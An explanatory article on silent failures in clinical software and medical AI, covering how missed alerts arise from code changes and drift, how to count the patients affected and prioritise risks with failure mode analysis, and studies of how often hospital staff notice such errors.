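# Detecting and correcting silent failures in clinical software and medical AI

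## What a silent failure is and how its harm is measured

A silent failure in medicine is an error by an automated system that produces no alarm, error message or visible stoppage for the people who depend on the system. Suppose a hospital's software reminds doctors to order a blood count for any patient who takes methotrexate, a drug that can damage the bone marrow, and who has gone three months without the test. One night the pharmacy changes the drug's internal code from 112 to 2045. The reminder rule still searches for 112, so from the next morning it matches no patients and the reminder stops appearing. Prescriptions still go through, doctors get no error message, and the program runs as its programmers wrote it. This example is imaginary, but *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes a real alert, for patients on the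 heart drug amiodarone, that a changed code disabled in much the same way.

Clinicians often learn of silent failures indirectly because the software gives no warning. *Why digital health fails silently* (Jabin, 2026) identifies unexpected clinical outcomes and discrepancies between two systems as the usual clues.

### Silent and loud failures

A loud failure is one users notice at once, such as an outage that blanks every screen or a flood of wrong alerts. Loudness is a poor guide to how serious a failure is, because staff can switch to paper within minutes when their screens go blank but carry on as usual when a reminder stops appearing.

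Reliability engineers make a similar distinction. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis and colleagues, 2004) separates signaled failures, for which a checking mechanism inside the system sends a warning, from unsignaled failures, for which no warning is sent. Clinicians can still miss a signaled failure if the warning goes to a server log nobody opens, and they can notice an unsignaled one if the screen goes dead. The paper uses "silent failure" more narrowly, for a system that delivers no service at all, so it would call the dead screen silent, although a hospital would not. The definition in *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a paper about AI agent software outside medicine, is closer to the medical sense. It requires the failure to continue for a period of time while the status indicators stay green.

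An alert can fail to fire when it should (a missed alert, or false negative) or fire when it should not (a spurious alert, or false positive). It can also fire for the right patient with the wrong text or advice, which *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, by Wright, Ai and colleagues, lists as a separate effect. Missed alerts tend to be silent, whereas a spurious alert appears in front of somebody who may know that the patient already takes the recommended drug. But two or three extra alerts a day can go unnoticed among the others, and if an alert that every doctor sees hourly stopped firing, somebody would probably ask about it within hours.

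A system error is one that software, an AI model or a device produces. A clinician error is one that a doctor, nurse or other professional makes, such as misreading a dose. The distinction is less clear when the design of a screen leads a clinician to make a mistake, so *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis of decision support, separates errors that the interface induces from errors in the system itself. If a menu puts two similar drug names side by side and a doctor picks the wrong one, the doctor has made the error. But other doctors will use the same menu, so such errors can recur across a hospital much as system errors do.

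### The kinds of system concerned

The electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which a hospital or clinic keeps patient records and places orders. A typical silent failure in an EHR is an order that leaves the doctor's screen but never reaches a laboratory. Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts, reminders or recommendations about a particular patient, such as the methotrexate reminder. Decision support dates from the 1980s and now commonly reaches clinicians through the EHR, according to *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020). Its rules therefore depend on codes and fields that other departments maintain, often for reasons unrelated to alerts.

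AI has widened the range of tasks that clinical software performs, and *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) names triage, diagnostic reasoning, medication management, documentation and advice to patients among its uses. Predictive models use data in the record to estimate a patient's risk of an event such as acute kidney injury, and imaging models mark suspected disease on a scan or a photograph of the eye. Developers train both on past cases instead of writing every rule by hand. A wrong risk score looks just like a right one because both appear as a number in the usual box. Telling them apart requires a reference result, which is a later finding, such as a biopsy or a confirmed diagnosis, that shows whether the output was correct. That result may take months, and it may never come for a patient whom the model wrongly cleared, because nobody orders the biopsy.

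Models are also subject to drift, a change over time in patients, equipment or practice that can make a model less accurate. A hospital may cause drift by buying a new scanner or starting to admit older patients, even if no one changes the model.

AI note-writing tools draft the clinical note from a conversation between clinician and patient. They can omit or invent details, and the invented text reads as smoothly as the rest, so a failure can be silent even when the error is visible on the screen. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, an analysis of discussions among clinicians, describes fluent errors, such as substituting one class of drug for another, that a reviewer cannot efficiently catch without knowing what happened in the encounter.

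Medical devices act directly on the body. An infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate, may shut off during use without warning. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* includes this among its alarm failures. Surgical robots hold instruments that a surgeon steers from a console, and a robot would be failing silently if its arm departed slightly from the surgeon's movements without a fault message. Some surgical systems use AI to interpret the camera picture. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* gives the example of a blurred or obscured view that causes an algorithm to miss an important anatomical structure.

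### The stages of a failure

After a failure starts, staff detect it, diagnose its cause, correct it and then care for the patients it affected. In the methotrexate hospital, the failure starts the morning after the code change. Staff detect it on day 290, when a pharmacist asks why a patient with a dangerously low blood count never had the routine test and the software team recognises that the reminder is not working. Three days later, an analyst diagnoses the cause by finding the old code in the rule. The corrected rule goes live on day 300, once the team has tested it. Staff then carry out a look-back, a search of past records for patients the failure affected, and call those patients in for the blood count they missed.

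Two intervals matter most for measurement. Detection time, here 290 days, runs from the start of the failure until someone recognises it as a failure. Correction time, here 10 days, runs from detection until the system works properly again or staff switch it off, and includes the search for the cause.

It can be hard to determine when a silent failure began. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a fault, the underlying defect, from a failure, which occurs only when the service departs from what it should be. A fault can lie dormant before it causes a failure. If the methotrexate reminder applied only to patients who had taken the drug for a year, and the new code appeared only on new prescriptions, the fault would date from the night of the change, but the first reminder would be missed a year later. The second date is the relevant one for counting affected patients.

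Detection also requires more than suspicion. A nurse who finds the reminders unreliable and keeps her own list of patients on methotrexate protects those patients, but the failure remains undetected and other patients are still exposed to it. Jabin argues that such workarounds can hide a weakness from the organisation and, once routine, make it part of normal practice.

Switching a system off immediately stops spurious alerts and wrong risk scores, but it doesn't help when the failure is a reminder that has stopped appearing. In that case, patients benefit only if staff learn that the reminder is missing and check by hand until it is repaired.

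### Counting the patients affected

A simple formula links these intervals to the number of people involved:

patients affected = eligible patients per day × share affected × (detection time + correction time)

Detection time and correction time are both measured in days. Eligible patients are those the system should handle, and the share affected is the fraction of them whose output the failure makes wrong or missing. Suppose that 40 patients on methotrexate visit the hospital's clinics each day and 10% of them are overdue for a blood count. The system then fails to issue reminders for four patients a day. If the failure takes 290 days to detect and another 10 to correct, it affects 40 × 10% × 300 = 1,200 patients.

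With these numbers, speed of detection matters far more than speed of repair. Halving the detection time to 145 days would lower the total to 620, while halving the correction time to 5 days would lower it only to 1,180. Repair time matters more for a loud failure, which users may report within the hour while the cause takes weeks to find.

The formula assumes that the same share of patients is affected every day, but many failures build up gradually. For example, if the new code appeared only on new prescriptions, the share would start near zero and rise as patients started treatment. A steady rise from 0 to 10% over the 300 days averages 5%, which gives 600 patients. When daily figures are available, adding them up is safer.

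The formula as worked above can also overstate the number of patients affected, because it counts each missed reminder as a separate patient. A patient who visits in March and again in April, overdue both times, loses two reminders and is counted twice. If each patient came three times, 1,200 missed reminders would mean 400 patients. Wright and colleagues give the same caution about their 2016 estimates, because one alert can fire repeatedly for one patient.

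Not every affected patient is harmed. Some doctors will order the blood count from memory, and most of the counts that nobody ordered would have been normal. Suppose doctors remember half the time, leaving 600 of the 1,200 patients untested, and one in fifty of those untested patients has a dangerously low count. Twelve people are then at risk of serious injury. How many of them are harmed depends on how quickly the look-back reaches them, and the formula doesn't include that delay.

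Detection times are biased because any collection of silent failures contains only those that somebody eventually found. *When Errors Become Narratives* acknowledges this limitation in its own set of cases. Failures that have not yet been found are missing from the average, and they may include the longest-running ones.

### Repeated errors and single errors

A rule in clinical software checks every patient the same way, so if it contains the wrong code, it gives the wrong answer for every eligible patient until somebody changes it. A clinician's slip, such as a misplaced decimal point or a forgotten test, usually affects one patient and is unlikely to be repeated with the next. Brookings' *Risks and remedies for artificial intelligence in health care* says that a flaw in one widely used AI system might injure thousands of patients, whereas any single provider's error can reach only a limited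 number.

An AI model may not make the same error every time. An imaging model may err only on scans from one type of machine, and a note-writing tool may produce different wording from the same conversation on two attempts. These errors still recur at some rate within a group of patients, and the share affected in the formula describes that rate.

Clinicians can repeat errors too. A doctor who has learned a wrong dose, or a surgeon with a faulty technique, may go on for years in good faith, because the error comes from a settled belief or habit rather than a lapse of attention. By the same formula, a doctor who makes such an error with one patient every working day would need 1,200 working days, roughly five years, to affect as many people as the methotrexate rule did in 300 days. The larger difference may be how likely the error is to be discovered. Patients move between doctors, and a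 colleague who does things differently may question an unusual dose. When the whole hospital relies on one rule, every colleague is missing the same reminder, so there is no differing practice to compare it with.

### Why an absence is hard to notice

Wright and colleagues open their 2016 paper with the Sherlock Holmes story in which the clue is a dog that did nothing in the night. Few people notice such clues. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect, which Cherubini (2013) describes as a predisposition in people and other animals to pay more attention to what happens than to what does not. One conjecture is that this habit is usually sensible because events are rarer than non-events, so they tend to carry more information.

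People usually overlook missing information unless something signals that it is missing, according to *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, a paper on how people judge products. At the hospital in the methotrexate example, that signal was the reminder to check the blood count. The doctors most likely to notice that the reminder is missing are those who remember the check without it, and they need the reminder least.

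The gap is even harder for any one doctor to notice because each doctor gets so few reminders. If the hospital loses four reminders a day across 20 doctors, each doctor loses an average of one every five working days. If reminders arrive at random, a doctor would get none in about 37% of working weeks even when the rule works. The hospital's weekly count drops from 20 to zero, which would almost never happen by chance, but no doctor sees that count.

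An empty screen can also mean that the patient's tests are up to date. Assuming so too readily is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output, or its silence, without enough checking. Organisations can make a similar mistake. Jabin argues in *Why health information technology safety problems remain invisible* (2026) that healthcare organisations often take the absence of major system failures as evidence that their digital risks are under control.

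## Listing the ways a system can fail without a signal

Staff rarely notice an alert that doesn't appear, so a hospital has to work out which silent failures are possible before it relies on a system. The usual method is failure mode and effects analysis, which hospitals adopted from manufacturing. A failure mode is one way a step in a process can fail. *Using Health Care Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (DeRosier, Stalhandske and colleagues, 2002) describes the version that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) adapted for its hospitals. A team of six to ten people draws the process as a numbered series of steps, divides each step into smaller ones, and lists the ways each smaller step could fail. The team includes an expert in the process and someone unfamiliar with it, who may question habits that the others take for granted.

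The worked example is a blood test for prostate-specific antigen, a marker of prostate cancer. Its failure modes include a broken centrifuge, which stops the work, and a result that nobody enters in the record, which leaves only a missing entry. For the methotrexate reminder, the steps would run from the pharmacy's drug list through the prescription and the rule's search to the message on the doctor's screen. The team would note at the first step that the pharmacy might change the drug's code.

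Teams that list possible failures from memory leave some out. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, asked two teams in an English hospital trust to analyse the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then examined 22 reports about these drugs from three years of the trust's incident database. Nine reports described failures that the teams had not listed. Seven of these concerned doses that patients never received, which was also the failure that staff reported most often. The sample is small and comes from one trust, but it supports the researchers' advice that teams consult sources beyond their own experience.

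### The 68 alert malfunctions

For alerts, one such source is the 2018 study by Wright and colleagues, then by far the largest published collection of malfunctions. The researchers held 92 interviews at five healthcare organisations and circulated an anonymous online form through professional mailing lists. They also searched for unrecognised cases by plotting daily alert counts to find sudden rises and falls, and by examining the comments that users typed when they overrode alerts. Four organisations supplied at least a year of counts from five EHRs, and one site supplied the comments.

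These methods produced 82 cases. The researchers dropped nine for lack of detail and five that seemed unrelated to decision support. The remaining 68 came from 14 US sites: eight academic medical centres, four large integrated health systems and two community hospitals. From the start, the researchers had left out most errors that testers caught before an alert went live.

The researchers sorted the malfunctions by cause, how people discovered them, when they began, and how they affected the alert. They identified ten causes. They considered adding clinical impact but had too little information, so their figures count malfunctions rather than injuries.

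| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Build error (sound design, wrongly entered) | 14 | An alert for an inhaled steroid also fires for the nasal spray |
| Conceptualization error (faulty design) | 11 | A rule for all heparins omits the low-molecular-weight ones |
| New code or term, rule not updated | 10 | A monitoring rule lacks a new form of a drug |
| Defect in the EHR software | 10 | An import routine scrambles diagnosis codes |
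| Move between computer environments | 7 | An untested rule goes live alongside a tested package |
| New value or unit | 6 | Stored weights change from pounds to kilograms |
| Fault in an external service | 4 | A drug classification service answers "false" to every query |
| Mismatch between alert text and logic | 3 | The text cites a diagnosis missing from the patient's problem list |
| Rule wrongly switched on or off | 2 | A flu vaccine reminder stays off because the person who enables it is on leave |
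| Unnoticed reuse of a component | 1 | A correction to one rule's definition of heart disease breaks another rule |

A code change can stop an alert or make it fire unnecessarily. In the methotrexate example, a new drug code stops the monitoring alert. If the laboratory changes the code for the monitoring test instead, the alert may keep firing for patients who have already had the test. A team that writes "code change" on its list therefore needs to trace each code separately.

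More failures occurred when hospitals moved rules between copies of the EHR than the researchers expected. Hospitals usually build a rule in one copy of the EHR, test it in a second and then move it to the live system. Several organisations had to rebuild their rules by hand at each stage. Some also forbade testing in the live system, which made it hard to confirm that a rule worked there.

The rule was faulty from its first day in use in 37 cases and failed later in the other 31. Better testing before launch might have caught many of the 37. To catch the other 31, a team would have had to review its list of possible failures whenever a drug, a test or a software version changed.

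The rule fired when it should not have in 33 cases and failed to fire when it should have in 18. In another 14, it fired for the right patients but with the wrong text or action, and in three it slowed the EHR. End users reported 37 of the malfunctions. Reviews of firing data revealed 17, override comments revealed five, and testing revealed five. Analysts found two by examining the data that fed a rule. One was found during a demonstration and another during the investigation of a different fault.

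These figures probably understate missed alerts, because users were much more likely to notice and report spurious ones. Suppose a hospital has 100 faults that cause spurious alerts and 100 that cause missed alerts, and users report 40 of the first kind but only 10 of the second. Its records would then show four times as many of the first kind, although the two are equally common. The interviews and the online form had the same weakness, since people could describe only malfunctions they knew about. Firing data help, but a sudden drop appears only if the alert once worked, so a reminder that has skipped a tenth of its patients since launch produces no drop.

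Even an alert that fires often can stop without anyone reporting it. One hospital in the study sent its imaging orders to an outside service that advised whether each scan was appropriate. When the connection failed, doctors saw none of these alerts for four days, and nobody complained. Automated monitoring detected the failure because the number of alerts had dropped from more than 1,000 a day to zero.

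### Drug lists that are too short or too long

Doctors need to monitor blood levels of the epilepsy drug carbamazepine. One medical centre in the 2018 study had a rule that suggested a blood test for outpatients who had been on the drug for at least 365 days and had not been tested in the past 365. The rule identified these patients by the codes of particular products. When regulators approved Equetro, a new extended-release brand, staff added it to the drug dictionary so that doctors could prescribe it, but not to the rule.

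Doctors then began prescribing Equetro in place of an older brand, Tegretol-XR. The alert did not appear for patients on Equetro but still appeared for those on the other brands, so a doctor who saw it for one patient had no reason to suspect it was missing for another. An analyst found the fault by looking at prescriptions for the drugs named in the rule. Tegretol-XR prescriptions had dropped suddenly when Equetro entered the dictionary.

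A list of silent failures can also be too long if it includes errors that users can see, such as spurious alerts. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which software mishandled the route by which a drug enters the body, such as by mouth, by injection or as eye drops. Three were missed alerts, four were spurious alerts, and two were tools that selected the wrong patients, one for a clinical trial and one for early COVID-19 vaccination.

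In one of the missed-alert cases, a hospital's software prompted doctors to offer treatment to smokers who were not taking any drug to help them quit. Its list of these drugs included varenicline, then sold only as a tablet. In 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The list was defined by ingredient, so the software added the spray automatically, and smokers who used it for their eyes no longer triggered the alert. One of the researchers discovered the error after he happened to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray. At several organisations, an alert that recommended beta-blockers for heart patients not already taking one failed in the same way when patients used timolol eye drops for glaucoma, which contain a beta-blocker.

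Automatic updating by ingredient would have prevented the Equetro failure, but it caused the varenicline one. The results differ because an alert goes missing when the list of drugs that trigger it is too short or when the list of drugs that exempt a patient from it is too long. A team therefore has to check both lists for every rule.

Sometimes a setting that applies to every drug causes the failure. One organisation's EHR did not warn about duplicate prescriptions if the two drugs were given by different routes. That makes sense for an antifungal shampoo and an antifungal tablet, but it also suppressed the warning when a patient already taking an oral anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, was prescribed an injectable one.

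Users' comments exposed three of the four spurious alerts, including one from a doctor who wrote "cyclosporine is eye drops!" No user complaint appears in the accounts of the three missed alerts. To find such errors without waiting for complaints, Wright and colleagues recommend searching for lists that contain both a form of a drug that acts throughout the body and a form that acts locally. They also suggest automatically notifying the software team whenever a known drug arrives in a new form.

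### Failures that AI models add

AI models that use patient records depend on the same codes and fields as alert rules, so they are exposed to the same faults. But while a rule that cannot find a drug code produces no alert, a model may still produce a risk score when the drug field is blank. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) includes missing values and default placeholders among the inputs that can lead to confident but wrong predictions.

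Inputs can also change without any single value being wrong, for example when a hospital uses a model trained on elderly patients in a younger population. Drift can change how much risk a given score represents. A model trained where 10% of patients develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, may underestimate the risk at a hospital where 20% do. The error is easy to overlook because the model may still rank patients correctly. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which seven models for acute kidney injury continued to rank patients well over nine years while their predicted probabilities moved away from the actual rates. If a hospital acts only on scores above 20%, it will miss a patient whose true risk is 30% but whose score is 15%.

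A vendor may also update a model without telling the hospital, especially if the model runs on the vendor's servers, and the update would then be missing from the hospital's change log. In another study that the review cites, researchers gave GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, the same radiology exam questions several months apart, and it chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. An update may not explain all of these differences, because language models can also answer the same question differently on the same day. To test for changes caused by an update, a hospital would first need to measure this ordinary variation.

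Like the note-writing tools, models that give written advice can invent or omit details. Two of the five sample cases in *AI Morbidity and Mortality* are omissions. In one, a model's advice on contraception didn't account for the patient's history of blood clots. In the other, the advice about surgery overlooked the effect of long-term steroid treatment, which can suppress the body's own production of stress hormones. An omission, unlike an invented statement, gives the reader nothing to check against the record. The cases illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

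A hospital's list of possible AI failures is more useful if it records the cause of each failure separately from what clinicians would see. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) reports 178 failures in 148 patients in England whose medicines a language model reviewed, and distinguishes the reasons for each failure from the form it took. On a hospital's list, the cause might be "vendor replaces the model" and the visible result "advice reads normally but omits kidney function". The visible result shows that anyone looking at the screen is unlikely to catch the failure.

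A second model may not catch the first one's errors, because both can make the same ones. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), 34 models answered clinical questions without reference material. More than half made a high-risk error on each of the 15 riskiest questions, and many chose the same wrong answer. These were the worst questions in the set, so they don't show how often models share errors in general. But a second model is least useful on questions like these, where its agreement would falsely reassure a doctor.

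### Scoring and ranking the failures

A long list of possible failures needs some order of priority. In the traditional form of the analysis, the team gives each failure three scores, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies them:

risk priority number = severity × frequency × difficulty of detection

Suppose two failures both score 8 for severity and 3 for frequency and differ only in difficulty of detection. A reminder that stops appearing scores 9, and a blank screen scores 2. Multiplying the three scores gives 8 × 3 × 9 = 216 for the missing reminder and 8 × 3 × 2 = 48 for the blank screen.

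*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024) applies the method to an imaging process in which AI might, for example, mark tumours on a scan. A hardware failure scored only 5, because it is rare and staff would almost certainly notice it. An unreliable model scored 240, the highest in the analysis, with the maximum of 10 for difficulty of detection. Mercolli and colleagues had no details of the model's reliability, so they deliberately assumed the worst case for detection. They argue that vendors should share their own risk assessments, since users must otherwise assume the worst.

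The main objection is that the scores are ranks, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Likewise, the hidden failure's score is 4.5 times the obvious one's, but its risk may not be 4.5 times as high. On the scale that Mercolli and colleagues used, a frequency score of 1 means that a failure occurs less than 0.01% of the time and a score of 10 means more than 5%, so the score rises tenfold while the frequency rises more than 500-fold.

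Shebl and colleagues also point out that only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as products, and that very different failures can share one. The hidden failure's score of 216, for instance, is also the score of a frequent but fairly minor failure with severity 3, frequency 8 and difficulty of detection 9. They add that small disagreements about ratings can matter. Raising severity by one point raises 3 × 8 × 8 = 192 to 256, but raises 8 × 3 × 8, also 192, only to 216.

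The cut-off for action also varies. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of studies in children's hospital care, includes studies that treated scores above 65, 150 or 212.5 as high-risk. The scales differed too, so a score from one hospital may mean little at another. A team can still use the products as a rough guide if it keeps the three separate scores beside them, so that it doesn't overlook a serious failure that is hard to detect but has a middling product.

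The VA's version drops the three-way product. One reason was practical: by the standard definitions, staff kept giving the maximum severity score of 10, since almost any failure in healthcare could injure a patient. VA National Center for Patient Safety's *The Basics of Healthcare Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (2001) has teams choose one of four levels of severity, from minor to catastrophic, and one of four levels of probability, from remote to frequent. They then look up a hazard score between 1 and 16 in a table and work through a decision tree:

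1. Is the hazard score 8 or higher? If so, the team goes to question 3.
2. If the score is lower, would this one failure cause the whole process to fail? If not, the team stops.
3. Does an effective control already exist? If so, the team stops.
4. Is the hazard so obvious that no control is needed? If so, the team stops. If not, it looks for causes and plans a remedy.

In the methotrexate example, a missing reminder is catastrophic because it could lead to a death. If the team expects this failure once in two to five years, its score in the table is 8. The team has to act because doctors' memories are not an effective control and nobody would see that the reminder was missing. A blank screen with the same severity and probability also scores 8, but the team would stop at the fourth question, if not before, because the failure is obvious. The tree separates the two failures without a detection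 score.

The objection to multiplying ranks still partly applies to the VA's table. Each number in it is the product of two ranks from 1 to 4, so a catastrophic but remote failure gets a 4, the same as a minor but frequent one. The second question partly makes up for this by keeping a low-scoring failure on the list if it would bring down the whole process.

The fourth question depends on the team's judgement of what staff will notice. DeRosier and colleagues count a hazard as obvious only if staff will discover it before it interferes with the task. Even with this strict test, a team assessing the imaging service in advance might have assumed that doctors would notice the loss of more than 1,000 alerts a day, and stopped analysing the hazard. The VA's instructions require the team to write down its reason for stopping, so a later reviewer could at least find the assumption and check it.

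## How soon clinician errors and system errors are noticed

A hospital can judge which failures staff would notice by looking at how many errors they notice now. Researchers have measured how many clinicians' errors are noticed by auditing patients' records and checking whether anyone had already caught the mistakes. In two Australian audits, staff had noticed roughly a quarter of the prescribing errors that could have caused real harm. The evidence on software comes mostly from case studies, a survey and interviews, and it includes alerts that failed for more than two years. Because the two sets of studies measure different things, they do not show which kind of error people notice sooner.

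### Harm that hospitals do not record

The US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), which audits federal health programmes, has compared hospitals' own records of harm with what its reviewers found in patients' charts. Its *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) found that 25% of hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, were harmed during their stays in October 2018. HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether incident reports or other monitoring had captured these events, and published the answers in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025).

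Fierce Healthcare's news article *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports answers from 154 hospitals about 266 patient harm events. The hospitals had captured 94 of the events (35%) and missed 49%. Investigators could not classify the other 16%, so the share captured is between 35% and 51%. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones.

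An earlier HHS OIG review, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, put the share at 14%. Part of the rise may come from a broader count, because the older figure covers incident reporting and the newer one also includes methods such as medical record reviews, which flagged 54% of the captured events.

These figures describe what hospitals record, and staff may notice much more. For example, a nurse may treat a patient's rash within the hour and never file a report. Staff said they had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and that another 18% were of a kind the hospital did not normally record.

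Harm is also different from error. HHS OIG judged that better care could have prevented 43% of the harm events. A patient with no known allergies who reacts to a first dose of penicillin has suffered harm, but nobody has made a mistake. A tenfold overdose that does no damage is an error, but a count of harm leaves it out.

### Prescribing errors and administration errors

Medication audits come closer to measuring what staff notice, because auditors look for signs that someone had already identified or corrected each error. *What are incident reports telling us?* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2015) audited 3,291 patient records at two Sydney teaching hospitals and found 12,567 prescribing errors. It classed 539 as clinically important, meaning likely to harm the patient. *Paediatric medication incident reporting* (Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues) used a similar method at two Australian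 children's hospitals between 2016 and 2020.

| Errors that researchers found | Number | Staff noticed | Staff reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically important prescribing errors, teaching hospitals | 539 | 118 (21.9%) | 7 (1.3%) |
| Potentially serious prescribing errors, children's hospitals | 2,224 | 580 (26.1%) | 25 (1.1%) |
| Prescribing errors that harmed a child | 40 | 7 (17.5%) | 4 (10.0%) |

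Staff noticed about 17 important errors for every one they reported at the teaching hospitals, and about 23 for every one at the children's hospitals. A hospital that relied on incident reports would therefore greatly underestimate how many mistakes its staff make and how often they catch them. Staff were not much more likely to notice an error if it caused harm, although 40 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

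The audits may undercount the errors that staff caught, since a pharmacist's call to a doctor about a wrong dose may not appear in the record. They also report the share of errors noticed, not how long it took to notice them. An error still unnoticed at the time of the audit might have been noticed the next day.

Colleagues have less opportunity to intervene in administration errors, in which a nurse gives the wrong drug or dose or gives it in the wrong way, than in prescribing errors. A prescription stays in the record, where a pharmacist and then a nurse can read it before the patient receives the drug. Once a nurse has injected a drug, staff can only monitor and treat the patient. In 775 incident reports from Sweden, Cottell, Wätterbjörk and Hälleberg Nyman (2020, *Medication‐related incidents at 19 hospitals*) found that prescribing and administration incidents were equally common, but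 that administration errors reached patients more often. Staff report so few errors that these reports may not be typical.

Direct observation gives a better count of administration errors. In the 2015 study, researchers watched 180 nurses give 7,451 doses. *Study medication error reporting not indicative of patient safety*, Macquarie University's summary of the results, puts the share of doses with at least one clinical error, such as a wrong dose, at 27.4%. In 10.2% the error could have harmed the patient. Nobody reported any of them. At the children's hospitals, Li and colleagues observed 5,137 doses and found 2,883 clinical errors, 144 of which harmed a child. They again found no incident reports. Some of the nurses may have realised their mistakes and kept quiet, so the lack of reports doesn't mean that nobody noticed.

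The share of errors that staff intercept nationally is unknown. *Prevalence and economic burden of medication errors in the NHS in England* (2018) estimates that 237 million medication errors occur each year, 72% of them with little or no potential for harm. The researchers thought staff probably catch many errors before they reach the patient, but could not say how many.

### Diagnostic errors

Medication audits reveal little about wrong diagnoses because an auditor checks each order against the diagnosis in the record. If that diagnosis is wrong, a drug ordered for it at the right dose still looks correct.

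A diagnostic error is usually noticed when a later event contradicts the diagnosis, and the delay depends on the disease as much as on the staff. A patient whose broken wrist was mistaken for a sprain may return within a week because it still hurts, while a patient whose early bowel cancer was missed may feel well for a year or more. Meanwhile, other doctors may copy the diagnosis into their own notes, which makes it look better supported than it is. Any average detection time for these errors, as for silent software failures, leaves out the ones nobody found.

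### How hospitals learn that decision support has failed

For their 2016 study, Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, who are usually doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical software. They emailed the survey to a professional mailing list in the United States and received 29 replies. Of these officers, 27 had experienced at least one decision support malfunction, and 11 had four or more a year.

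Twenty-four officers had learned of malfunctions from users, and 14 had noticed them while using the system themselves. Only nine had found any through continued testing, and only six through reports on the decision support's performance. No officer was totally confident that the hospital's procedures would prevent or catch every malfunction before it reached users. Two were very confident, and 18 were "not very" or "not at all" confident.

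The sample was small, and because the officers chose whether to reply, those who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to take part. But the two officers who reported none may have had malfunctions they did not find. The survey had no question about how long each malfunction had lasted.

### How long malfunctions last

The same study reports how long four malfunctions lasted at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The researchers estimated how many alerts were missing or surplus by comparing the actual count with the number expected from periods when the alert worked.

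| Malfunction | Duration | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid-test reminder omits new amiodarone patients | Code change in November 2009, discovery in February 2013 | 9,774 alerts missed | The reminder failed in a demonstration |
| Lead-test reminder for two-year-olds stops | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missed | Researchers looked back at alert counts |
| Software upgrade sets off reminders for the wrong patients | A few days | 859,182 surplus alerts | Many users reported it immediately |
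| Reminder suggests antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, to patients already on one | 19 days | 69,592 surplus alerts | Users began reporting it almost immediately |

The amiodarone reminder applied only to patients who had taken the drug for at least a year, so the code change had no effect until late 2010. The error then went unnoticed for about 27 months, and the software team corrected the rule the day after it was detected. Users complained about the antiplatelet reminder almost at once, but the technical teams needed nearly three weeks to find and fix the cause, a fault in an outside service that classifies drugs.

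Nobody knows how long it took to detect the failure of the lead-test reminder. The reminder stopped after someone added two conditions to its rule, apparently by accident, and resumed in 2011 after someone removed them. Neither change appears in the log that staff kept by hand. Whoever removed the conditions may have noticed the failure or just been tidying the rule.

Four cases from one hospital show that a hospital with experienced software staff can miss a failure for years. They are not enough to establish a typical detection time, especially since the researchers found two of them by chance or by a special search. The researchers were also surprised to learn that users often knew about malfunctions that the developers and the hospital's safety leaders were mostly unaware of.

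### Errors that prescribing software invites

Other studies examine mistakes that doctors make because of how prescribing software works. Westbrook, Baysari and colleagues (2013) call these system-related errors in *The safety of electronic prescribing*. They counted an error as system-related if the software's design or functions had very probably contributed to it and another cause, such as not knowing the drug, was unlikely.

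One doctor, for example, wanted to prescribe oral drops of the antifungal drug nystatin four times a day. The doctor selected the cream, which was at the top of a long menu, and then edited the order. The final order was to apply 10 ml of cream every four days, so the formulation, dose, route and frequency were all wrong.

The researchers audited 629 admissions at two teaching hospitals in Sydney that used different commercial systems. They found 1,164 prescribing errors, and 493 (42%) were system-related. Ward staff had noticed 66 of the 493 (13.4%), including 34 caught by hospital pharmacists. Staff had noticed three of the 11 system-related errors that could have been serious.

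Most of the 493 errors were slips by users, but in eight the software's preset order was wrong, so a doctor who picked the intended item would still have prescribed incorrectly. The hospital had reviewed its preset orders before use but missed these mistakes among thousands of correct orders. It corrected all eight after the study.

The true share of errors that staff noticed could be higher or lower than 13.4%. Staff may have corrected some errors without leaving a note. But an auditor cannot recognise a wrong selection that happens to suit the patient's condition, so the study probably missed some errors that staff also missed.

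*Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time* (Kinlay, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews at three Sydney hospitals with 15 clinicians and 10 staff who set up or supported the record system. The interviewees said that front-line clinicians find most system-related errors, with pharmacists finding them when they review a patient's medicines and nurses when they check an order before giving the drug. Some added that this is hard for nurses, who have to work out from the order what the doctor meant to prescribe.

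The software teams depended heavily on these clinicians. One informatics pharmacist said, "you don't have anything that can alert you". The teams did run reports to see whether an error formed a pattern across the hospital, and tests of new functions exposed a few more errors. For instance, a project team building a new cancer module found that chemotherapy prescriptions did not display every part of the order.

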